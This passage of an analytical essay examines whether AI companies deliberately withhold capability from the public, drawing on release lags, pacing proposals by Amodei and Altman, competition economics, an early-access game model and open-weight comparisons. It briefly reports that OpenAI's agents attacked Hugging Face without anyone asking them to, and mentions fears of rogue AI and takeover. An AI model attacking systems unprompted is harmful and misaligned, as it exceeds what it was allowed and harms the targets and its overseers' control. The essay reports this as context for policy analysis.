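The public rate falls below the internal rate by the amount the unreleased stock grows each year. Portioning can therefore keep the public rate down only as long as that stock keeps growing. To hold the public rate at 11.25 points a year for four years, the laboratory in the second row of the table would need a lag of 14 months and a stock of 17.5 points by the end. That stock would be larger than the public frontier's gain between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. It would be hard to hide from hundreds of employees, and a rival that released its own progress would soon be far ahead.

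A growing stock does not prove portioning, because the stock also grows when research speeds up and release policy stays the same. With a constant lag of three months, the stock is 3.75 points when research advances at 15 points a year and 7.25 points when it advances at 29. Measuring the lag in months as well as the stock in points helps to distinguish the two causes. If the stock grows while the lag stays the same, faster research is the more likely cause.

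Some unreleased models should not count towards the stock, because a company cannot ration a model that doesn't work yet. Amodei writes that companies use spare chips partly to train larger models that are not yet ready or that need more than one attempt.

### What disclosure would reveal

This test requires scores for a laboratory's best internal model and its best public one, on the same scale and at two or more known dates. No current law clearly requires a company to publish these scores.

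California's SB 53 requires companies to send quarterly summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Officials could learn from them that a company is using an unreleased model, but the company could describe the risks and its safeguards without giving a capability score or the date the model first worked. The EU's code of practice leaves a similar gap. Under either, officials could learn that a company has a stock of unreleased models without learning whether that stock is growing.

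Independent evaluators working inside a company could measure the lag directly if they had access to every major checkpoint and tested each one as it appeared. In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported that month.

The public would learn the result only to the extent that the evaluators were allowed to publish it, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. But a quarterly score for the best internal model, with the date of the checkpoint, would be enough to test for portioning, because it would show whether the stock of unreleased capability was growing. A company could publish that without describing its methods, although its rivals would learn how far ahead it was.

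## Testing stated release policy against conduct

In March 2024, Lex Fridman asked Sam Altman on the Lex Fridman Podcast whether OpenAI's research would bring more leaps like ChatGPT. Altman gave both explanations for small steps within three minutes. He first said that progress felt continuous to him. When Fridman replied that it looked like leaps from outside, Altman said that OpenAI releases each generation rather than building in secret, partly because "AI and surprise don't go together". He added that if people still saw leaps, perhaps OpenAI should release "even more iteratively".

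Altman made a factual claim, that OpenAI's research advances smoothly, and a policy claim, that the company tries to avoid surprising people. The factual claim was his impression, but OpenAI could check it against the scores of its internal checkpoints. Either claim could be true without the other, because a laboratory can release a sudden advance in stages to make it less surprising, or shock people by releasing a year of steady progress all at once.

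Altman said in the exchange that he did not know what releasing more iteratively would mean, so it was not an admission that OpenAI was rationing its progress. Releasing more iteratively could mean quite different things. Suppose a laboratory gains 15 points a year steadily and releases one model a year. Ignoring testing time, its customers are 7.5 points behind the laboratory on average. If it released its latest checkpoint every two months instead, the steps would shrink from 15 points to 2.5, and its customers would be 1.25 points behind on average. A laboratory that makes a 15-point gain all at once could also release it in steps of 2.5 points every two months, but its customers would be 6.25 points behind on average over the year.

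Fridman joked about versions 4.71 and 4.72, then pointed out that people like milestones. Altman said OpenAI likes them too. He thought the company was getting this "a little bit wrong" and might release GPT-5 differently.

### From GPT-2 to a general policy

OpenAI had already staged the release of GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. In 2019, it released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. The full model already existed in February, when OpenAI gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration.

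The public therefore waited nine months for a finished model and received a twelvefold increase in size in three steps. This was a staged release, but it doesn't meet the strict definition of portioning, because OpenAI said it was worried about misuse. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that critics at the time called those worries overblown and that some suspected a publicity stunt.

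In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI made gradual release a general policy. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans" and argued that a gradual transition to such systems would give people time to understand them, adapt the economy and pass laws. It wanted to release systems and learn from them in short cycles.

OpenAI also wrote of "deploying less powerful versions of the technology", which could mean releasing each system before a stronger one exists, or releasing weakened versions of the best systems it already has. The first reading is more likely, because OpenAI says in the surrounding text that it wants to deploy successively more powerful systems as it creates them.

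In its 2023 policy, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. It gave no measure for telling when that had happened.

### The argument from continuous progress

By 2025, OpenAI had a fuller argument for the policy. In OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single discontinuous moment, and now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Its case for iterative deployment needs four premises:

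1. AI progress is continuous.
2. Each system is therefore enough like the next for safety lessons to carry over.
3. Developers can learn some of those lessons only when people use the system in the real world.
4. What developers and society learn from a release is worth more than the harm it does.

If all four hold, releasing models makes later ones safer. OpenAI leaves the fourth mostly implicit but accepts that it could fail. In that case, it says it might limit a model to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself.

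OpenAI presents small gains in capability as a fact about the technology and small releases as its response. It calls the steady growth in usefulness an advantage for safety because the world gets to experience better capabilities a little at a time. On this account, the company only has to release improvements as they come instead of saving them up.

Outsiders can't confirm the first premise from the public series of models, because OpenAI's release decisions helped shape that series. The first reasoning models are also an exception to the premise. They brought a jump of about six points, and OpenAI calls them a "new paradigm" in the same document that describes progress as continuous.

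When research produces a sudden, large advance, a company committed to iterative deployment cannot both release each system as soon as it is ready and avoid shocks. To avoid a shock, it would have to hold part of the advance back. The company might therefore release the advance in small steps precisely when its claim of continuous progress was wrong.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, questioned the second premise. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases minor changes very often, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, questioned the fourth premise. He said gradual rollouts could expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers had dealt with them.

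### The dispute over GPT-2

In its 2025 account, OpenAI cites GPT-2 as an example of its old view that progress would be discontinuous, with AGI arriving suddenly. The company says this view led it to treat the model with caution out of proportion to its apparent power.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2 and rejects this account. He says the staged release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, since OpenAI shared lessons at each stage, and that no part of it depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He also thinks the new account shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who wants caution, requiring them to first show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

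The release dates support Brundage's description of what OpenAI did, but they cannot show what its staff believed about AGI, and staff may have supported the same schedule for different reasons. OpenAI is also right that it initially withheld the full model. But if Brundage is right about the motive, iterative deployment in 2019 included withholding a finished model for nine months. In its 2025 version of the policy, OpenAI puts far more weight on releasing systems so that people can learn from them. The term "iterative deployment" can therefore cover both a long release lag and a short one.

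### How slow is gradual?

In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander argued that OpenAI's conduct did not match its case for gradual change. Under a truly gradual policy, he wrote, a company would release one system, wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and was about to announce GPT-4 when he wrote. Alexander thought nobody believed society had even partially adapted to any of these.

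He then suggests three defences of moving fast, though he says he is guessing at OpenAI's reasoning. The first is that safety researchers learn more from advanced models than weak ones, so a laboratory with a lead should save its slowdown for later. The second is that fast research now could make later progress more gradual. Once researchers have found most of the easy improvements to algorithms, further gains will need more chips, which take time to buy and are hard to hide. If the easy improvements remain undiscovered, a future AI system could find them quickly and advance suddenly. The third is that rapid progress might produce a frightening but limited accident early enough for the world to respond.

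Alexander doubted all three. Rivals had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so he saw little sign of a lead that anyone could use later. Safety researchers told him they already had plenty to study. And the plan could work only if the companies now racing became careful when the stakes were highest.

The disagreement is partly about pace and partly about the size of the steps. Iterative deployment can make the steps smaller without giving society the slower pace that Alexander wanted.

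OpenAI's later conduct fits a policy of learning from users better than one of giving society time to adapt. By Segreto's count, the company released models about three times as often in 2026 as in 2024. If OpenAI had timed its releases to let society adapt, the gaps between them should have grown as models became more capable and disruptive. Short gaps fit the rapid cycles of learning that OpenAI asked for in 2023.

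The word "continuous" adds to the confusion. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend they would have predicted from past data, however steep. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, though pieces in this series give only their authors' views.) OpenAI also predicts that AI will change the world more than it has changed since the 1500s, starting within a few years. The MIRI response argues that being able to predict such a change would not make it gradual or safe.

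When progress is faster, a developer has to release more often to keep each model similar to the last, which leaves less time to learn from each one. At 15 points a year, a developer that wants steps of two points has about seven weeks between releases. At 60 points a year, it has 12 days to observe how people use the model, find the problems and fix them before the next release. OpenAI could reply that its argument depends on the size of the steps and not on the pace, but the policy could keep every step small and still fail at its main purpose.

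### From pacing releases to pacing development

Anthropic's stated strategy has been to lead the field while showing that careful development can succeed commercially. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top" because he expects rivals to copy practices that attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to serve its mission.

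Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic does this sometimes but not always, and that in some cases it may have had little choice. Amodei's claim would be evidence of deliberate delay only if he named particular models and the dates when Anthropic could have released them.

Anthropic's leader did not favour slowing research until 2026. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

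Amodei's new proposal was to slow the rate at which companies improve their models. It would begin with outside evaluators who have employee-like access, followed by agreements among companies in democratic countries and then a global agreement. Training would continue in the meantime. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he also suggested checkpoints at which a model above a set level of capability would need evidence of particular safety properties before it could advance or be released.

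*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already discussed a possible joint pause with his staff. He endorsed Amodei's call within days. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did too, though his endorsement is weak evidence of how Google will schedule its Gemini models. Alberto also reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's response was hostile. The Hugging Face attack was close to the limited accident in Alexander's third defence, but it influenced company leaders more than governments.

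Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, also endorsed the call, although Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

Musk's version of restraint would increase the stock of unreleased capability. Amodei's version would slow the growth of the internal frontier itself, so the stock need not grow. A test that measures only growth in the stock would therefore detect Musk's version but miss Amodei's.

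When a company deliberately slows its own research, the steps that "the technology alone" would produce become hard to define, because they are the steps the company could have produced at full effort, which nobody observes. Technical progress and strategy were never entirely separate, since laboratories have always chosen how many chips and people to devote to research. But a deliberate slowdown makes gradual technical progress itself partly a matter of strategy. The evidence for such a slowdown lies in inputs such as staffing, chips and the start dates of training runs.

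### What the pacing measures would change

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was postponing pretraining of its next model from that month to January, although smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

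This delay comes before the new model exists, so it doesn't lengthen the release lag, but customers would still get the model at least six weeks later than they otherwise might have. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei calls this substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The aim is to stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor.

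How much a wait slows progress depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic finished three unreleased models roughly six weeks apart in 2026. If all work on the next model stopped for 14 days each time, the interval would rise to eight weeks and the rate of progress would fall by a quarter. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce the rate by about 60–70%. These slowdowns are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

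Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself, with waits totaling just 84 days. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a first small step, so the sensible test is whether Anthropic lengthens it.

OpenAI's position has also changed. In 2024, Altman called iterative deployment one of the best things the company had done. After the Hugging Face attack, he said it would be "very bad" if the industry treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In October, he presented three proposals for pacing to employees, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the developers would struggle to agree on any of them.

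An OpenAI essay published on 30 November proposes limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, with safeguards required before models pass successive thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that it promises to publish its progress. If the figures come with dates and include unreleased models, outsiders will be able to see whether OpenAI's pretraining has slowed, though they would still learn little about post-training.

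Promises about pacing also need checking against what companies do. Amodei and Altman promised evaluators access that could show whether research had slowed, but Mowshowitz says the companies have not fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the pace at all, because his company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when he made the proposal.

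### What each statement predicts

A statement of policy is useful evidence only if it rules something out. The main ones make different predictions about dates and scores:

| Stated position | Conduct it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Research progress is continuous | Internal checkpoints improve in small steps | A large gain between internal checkpoints made close together |
| Release each system when it is ready | Short release lags | A finished, tested model stays internal while a weaker one launches |
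| Avoid shocks | Large research gains reach the public in parts | A large gain arrives in one release |
| Give society time to adapt | Longer gaps after disruptive models | Gaps shorten however disruptive the models are |
| Withhold new capabilities | The unreleased stock grows | The stock stays the same or shrinks |
| Slow development | Internal progress slows as staff and chips move to other work | Internal scores rise as fast as before |

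Statements made before a decision deserve more weight than explanations given afterwards. If a company announces a rule in advance, others can check whether it follows that rule. Later explanations are harder to test because people can easily fit the same events to two different accounts, as they did in the dispute over GPT-2.

A laboratory's sincere intention to release models gradually does not show that its policy had that effect. In 2024, Altman wanted to avoid shocks but admitted that OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark". Steps between models can also shrink unintentionally, for example because testing becomes cheaper. And if one laboratory slows down while its rivals do not, its models will improve more slowly, but the pace of the public frontier may hardly change.

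OpenAI's first reasoning models show how much we can learn about release strategy from a company's statements. Six months after Altman wondered about releasing more iteratively, OpenAI released o1-preview in September, followed by the full o1 in December. This fits a policy of avoiding shocks, but it also fits OpenAI releasing o1-preview while it was still working on o1. If the full model was ready in September, Altman's remark is some evidence that OpenAI held it back to soften the jump. If it was not ready until December, customers got each version about as soon as they could have.

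## Whether holding back would pay

A laboratory that sells a weaker model than it could gives up sales, and a rival may offer customers something better. If rivals are close behind and customers switch readily, the laboratory would probably lose more than it gained by holding back, so it would be unlikely to keep a much stronger model unreleased for long.

This argument also limits how much a laboratory could hide. Suppose its best internal model is *m* points ahead of the best public model from any rival. If it keeps its own public model at least level with that rival model, it can hold back at most *m* points. Withholding slows public progress only while the amount held back grows, so a laboratory that starts with nothing held back can lower its public rate by at most *m/y* points a year over *y* years. If its lead stays at three points, a laboratory improving by 15 points a year could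 slow its public progress to 13.5 points a year for two years.

The limit loosens if the lead grows, or if rivals are withholding too.

### Testing the premises

The claim that rivals are close is well supported. The median time at the top of the ECI was 49 days, and free models follow within months. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, passed Claude Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks after 4.8 months. Even unusual jumps may not give one company much of a lead. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw some of its largest ever gains in hacking ability in April 2026, and they came from two companies' models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

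The claim that customers switch to better models is weaker, because many of them switch to cheaper ones. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models took the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems. It also says that most corporate work does not need the smartest model. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that most people who use Claude probably don't reach it through OpenRouter.

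Price differences are large enough to matter. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, both always solved some of the tasks. At the developers' advertised prices, those tasks cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. A customer with only such tasks would gain nothing from a smarter model, so a developer would not lose that customer by withholding one.

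Other customers stay because of the product built around the model. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their composite. They credit Anthropic's tools and suspect that benchmarks miss much of what matters in real work.

Laboratories need revenue. A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues thought people overrate the chance that secret models exist, because laboratories have to raise about $20 billion a year and show investors growing sales. That pressure is strongest for companies that depend on selling access to their models. A laboratory inside a large technology company could wait longer to release a model.

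### Where the competition argument fails

A laboratory with a secure lead loses little by waiting to release its best model. If it is ten points ahead of its rivals, it can sell a model five points below its best and still have the best product on the market.

Internal research is a less clear exception. Suppose a new model makes a laboratory's research 20% faster. If the laboratory normally gains 15 points a year, using the model for three months adds about 0.75 points. But the laboratory gets that gain whether or not it sells the model, so it has a reason to withhold the model only if serving customers takes chips away from research, or if rivals would use the model to speed up their own work.

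Coordination can also make withholding profitable. Suppose two companies each earn $10 million a month if both hold back a new model. If both release it, each earns $8 million, because the model is expensive to serve and neither gains customers. If only one releases it, that company earns $14 million and the other earns $4 million. In a single month, each earns more by releasing, whatever the other does. But if a release by one makes the other release from then on, the first company gains $4 million once and loses $2 million in every later month. Holding back is then the better choice if the companies expect to compete for more than two months afterwards.

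An arrangement between two leading developers to hold back would be easy to police because releases are public, but hard to protect from outsiders. Once a third developer offers a comparable model, both companies lose customers by waiting, so the time open-weight models take to catch up roughly limits how long the two could profit from holding back.

Companies that share a safety concern can hold back in the same way without any agreement, since each may decide on its own that release is too dangerous. In August 2026, Z.ai at first gave its GLM-5.3 model only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. The company also delayed publishing the model's weights while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai's business depends on open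 models, so it had a commercial reason not to wait.

### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues asked their 25 interviewees whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The other six gave mixed answers, and three of them thought it would vary by company.

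The result is less one-sided than the finding that 17 out of 25 expected more models to stay internal. That expectation is broader, since a company could keep more models internal and still release some that help with research.

Of the 25 interviewees, 11 worked or had worked at frontier companies, 9 were academics, and 5 came from other companies or nonprofits. Ten joined through personal contacts or recommendations. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the transcripts into categories of opinion, and a single researcher identified the reasons people gave. The percentages therefore can't be generalized to all AI researchers.

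The interviewees may also have had different systems in mind. The study's definition covered any AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which might describe a good coding assistant or a system that does research on its own. A company could easily sell the coding assistant while keeping the research system for internal use.

Besides financial pressure, the most common reason for expecting release was government intervention, which came up in seven interviews. Four interviewees thought that laboratories know little about most other industries, so they would earn more by selling even research-capable models to people who do. Three doubted that secrecy could last, because staff move, information leaks and rivals make the same discoveries.

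### Motives for holding back

Serving cost can make a finished model unprofitable. Suppose a new model needs four times as many chips per answer as the old one. If the company has no spare chips, customers must pay four times as much per answer for the new model to earn the same revenue. A company that expects them to pay only twice as much will keep selling the old model or distil the new one. Altman gave public support for this motive in 2025, when he said OpenAI had better models it lacked the capacity to offer. His statement shows a shortage but not how OpenAI chose to divide its chips between customers and research. As an illustration, one interviewee thought $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would heavily favour using the chips for research.

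AI companies' fear of distillation is also documented. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from interacting with the model. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into other models. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) reports that American AI companies want the government to regulate the practice. But the claim that a laboratory kept back a particular model for this reason is conjecture.

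The most common reason for secrecy given in the interviews was the wish for a research advantage, but the interviewees were making predictions. Anthropic's stated policy partly conflicts with this motive, because its 14-day wait limits its own researchers' use of a new model. It would be evidence of the motive if a company held back a model that its staff had used heavily for months, even though the model had passed the company's safety tests and the company had enough chips to offer it to customers.

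Misuse risk is the best-documented motive for holding back a model. OpenAI gave it as the reason for releasing GPT-2 in stages, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The motive is strongest for open-weight developers, who can't withdraw a model or monitor its use once people have downloaded it. But companies have good reason to publicize safety motives and keep quiet about commercial ones, so counting documents would exaggerate the role of safety.

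The idea that companies hold back models as a marketing tactic is mostly conjecture. A company that says its model is too powerful to release may impress investors, attract staff and make customers want the model more. Some critics suspected OpenAI of this in 2019. A company that was sincerely concerned would make the same announcement, so the wording can't reveal the motive. If the company released the model soon afterwards without adding safeguards or learning anything new about the risk, that would be stronger evidence of marketing.

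The idea that laboratories save improvements to answer a rival's launch is also conjecture, and the benefit of waiting fades quickly. At the earlier invented figure of $20 million a year per unreleased point, holding back a three-point improvement for two months would cost $10 million. In that time the frontier, rising at 15 points a year, would gain 2.5 points, so little of the surprise would remain.

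Same-day launches are weak evidence for this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. At the release rates Segreto found for 2026, launches on random days would have about a one in five chance of coinciding at least once in seven months. Even if a company did time its launch to a rival's, it may have waited only a few days, which would hardly affect the size of the step.

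### A model of early access

If a laboratory delays a release to prevent misuse, the delay can have a benefit that the competition argument leaves out. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *The Oracle's Gambit* to study a laboratory that gives people who repair software access to a new model before attackers can get it.

The game's three players are a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and chooses a head start of *W* rounds, each representing a week. The defender gets the new model at once, while the attacker must use the previous one until the head start ends. The laboratory can also release the model to both immediately or withhold it from both.

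The defender and attacker then race to patch or exploit one to three flaws in some software. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then install it gradually. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also compare the old and new software to see what changed.

The laboratory chooses *W* to maximise

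*U(W) = D(W) − cW*

where *D* is the defender's welfare and *c* is the cost to the laboratory of each week's delay.

Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert, who estimated from benchmark results how likely each AI model was to help complete each stage in a week. A stage with a probability *p* of success takes 1/*p* weeks on average. For Claude Opus 4.6, the panel's estimates were 0.22 for finding a flaw and 0.14 for writing an exploit, so the attacker needs about 11.7 weeks. Adding up the stages for other combinations shows why a head start helps:

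| Models in use | Attacker has an exploit (weeks) | Defender ships a patch (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both use Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defender uses Mythos Preview, attacker uses Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

These averages leave out the attacker's option of studying the patch. If both sides get Mythos Preview, the attacker's lead grows from 1.5 weeks to about three. If only the defender gets it, the patch arrives first, but users still need time to install the patch. The researchers assumed full coverage would take nine weeks, based on how long software companies take to fix known flaws.

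For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate release to 0.27. With one flaw, the best head start was 12 weeks. When the researchers varied the panel's estimates at random, some head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which pair of models they compared.

The length of the delay depends heavily on *c*, for which there is no public data. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose 0.05 from those that did not make the decision obvious. They also assumed that the laboratory gives the defender's welfare full weight. The 24-week head start improved that welfare by 3.48 units and cost the laboratory 1.2. If the laboratory gave it only a third of that weight, this head start would be slightly worse for the laboratory than immediate release, though a shorter one might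 still be better.

The game leaves out rival laboratories, and that omission matters most for a delay this long. An attacker who can't use the withheld model may soon have an open-weight model that is nearly as good. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

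Some defenders have used a head start well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with early access to Mythos Preview, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that the access was useful, though the count doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented.

The Oracle's Gambit supports a restricted release for a model with dangerous skills. It gives no reason to keep a model entirely internal, because the defender then gets no advantage. It also can't show what motivated any real company, and it has little bearing on ordinary small steps between models, because most of them involve no large gain in hacking ability.

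### Comparing developers

If portioning by a few laboratories caused the small steps, developers without that policy should take larger ones. Open-weight developers are the obvious comparison, since they usually give away their models and have less to gain from rationing them. The May 2026 edition of the ECI includes successive models from Moonshot and Z.ai, as well as from the closed laboratories. These averages, calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates, can't be combined with those from the September edition:

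| Series | Type of developer | Average step (points) | Average interval (days) | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 to K2.6 | Open-weight | 2.8 | 71 | 14 |
| GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 2.9 | 63 | 17 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, standard versions | Closed | 2.1 | 65 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.7 | Closed | 3.8 | 85 | 16 |

The open-weight developers took small steps too. Their average steps lie between OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but the differences mean little because each series has only three or four steps and every score has a wide interval. Steps of two or three points can therefore be explained without portioning. The comparison would be stronger if the open developers worked independently of the closed ones.

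Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. At 15 points a year, gaining 8 points should take more than six months. The two figures differ because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up once it is no longer significantly worse than the closed one. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag becomes six months.

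The lag in hacking ability is similar or longer. In mid-2026, AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on simulated attacks against whole networks it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. By either estimate, the 168-day head start would end about when attackers could get comparable skills from an open model.

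AISI warns that the narrower gap it found does not show whether open models will soon match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### Why followers may take small steps too

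Distillation can make one company's release strategy affect the size of another company's steps. If a laboratory releases a twelve-point gain in four equal quarterly parts, a rival that trains on its outputs may also improve by about three points a quarter. The rival's small steps would then result from the first laboratory's strategy, even though the rival held nothing back. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can make training several times more efficient, so the effect could be substantial.

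Open developers also copy methods. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1-preview showed that reasoning training worked. If a developer learns each new method from the leaders' public models, its releases can't show what the leaders would have released if they hadn't delayed.

Hardware complicates the comparison. Developers depend on similar generations of chips, so a limit on chip supply could hold them all to small steps at the same time. But some have far more chips than others. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Small steps from a company with far fewer chips may be weak evidence of what Anthropic could have released.

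The gap between open and closed models is probably larger than measured. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not published, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found a lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, compared with four to six on public ones. Some of that difference may come from testers running open models through outside services that serve them badly.

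Unreleased closed models also make the gap look smaller. If both kinds of developer delay their releases, the gap between their research is

*research gap = public gap + closed release lag − open release lag*

Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, the public waited 114 days for Fable. If closed laboratories typically take that long to release a model and open developers take one month, a four-month gap between public releases would mean a research gap of nearly seven months. Official reviews may add to the difference in release delays. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones.

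Changes in the gap are more informative than its size. If closed laboratories were holding back more each year while everyone's research continued as before, open models should have been catching up with the public frontier. But Epoch's average lag rose from three months, for the period January 2023 to October 2025, to four months in early 2026. The LessWrong post also finds a growing gap since R1. Cloutier and colleagues find that the gap is shrinking, with open models matching the first closed model of each era in about half the time it took in the previous era. Their measure follows a few landmark models, while the other two cover many models or benchmarks.

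The broader measures are some evidence that portioning has not increased, though faster research at the closed laboratories could have hidden an increase. The period Epoch studied also ends in May 2026, less than two months after Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview.

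## Worked example: from GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Many users and commentators saw only a small improvement, and some concluded that AI progress was slowing.

### How people received GPT-5

Much of the anger was about losing GPT-4o rather than about capability. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and its other ChatGPT models at launch, and many users missed GPT-4o's warmer manner. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the response the largest user backlash in the company's history. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days.

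A technical fault made the first impression worse. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 consists of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between the two for each question. The router did not work for part of the first day, and Altman admitted in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result.

Other critics did mean capability, but they compared GPT-5 with different things. One told Fortune (2025) that each earlier generation had brought a massive jump, but "four to five was not noticeably better". John Licato, an AI researcher at the University of South Florida, told Krietzberg in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, "This is GPT-4.2". He said the model was better, but he expected people to be disappointed because of "the big version number". Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called the model an incremental improvement and cited the mathematician Daniel Litt, who had noticed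 no gain in his own work.

### Measuring the step

The size of the step depends on which model a person used before. These figures come from the September 2026 edition of the index by Epoch AI:

| Previous model | ECI | Step to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 2.9 |
| o3-pro | 147.5 | 2.5 |

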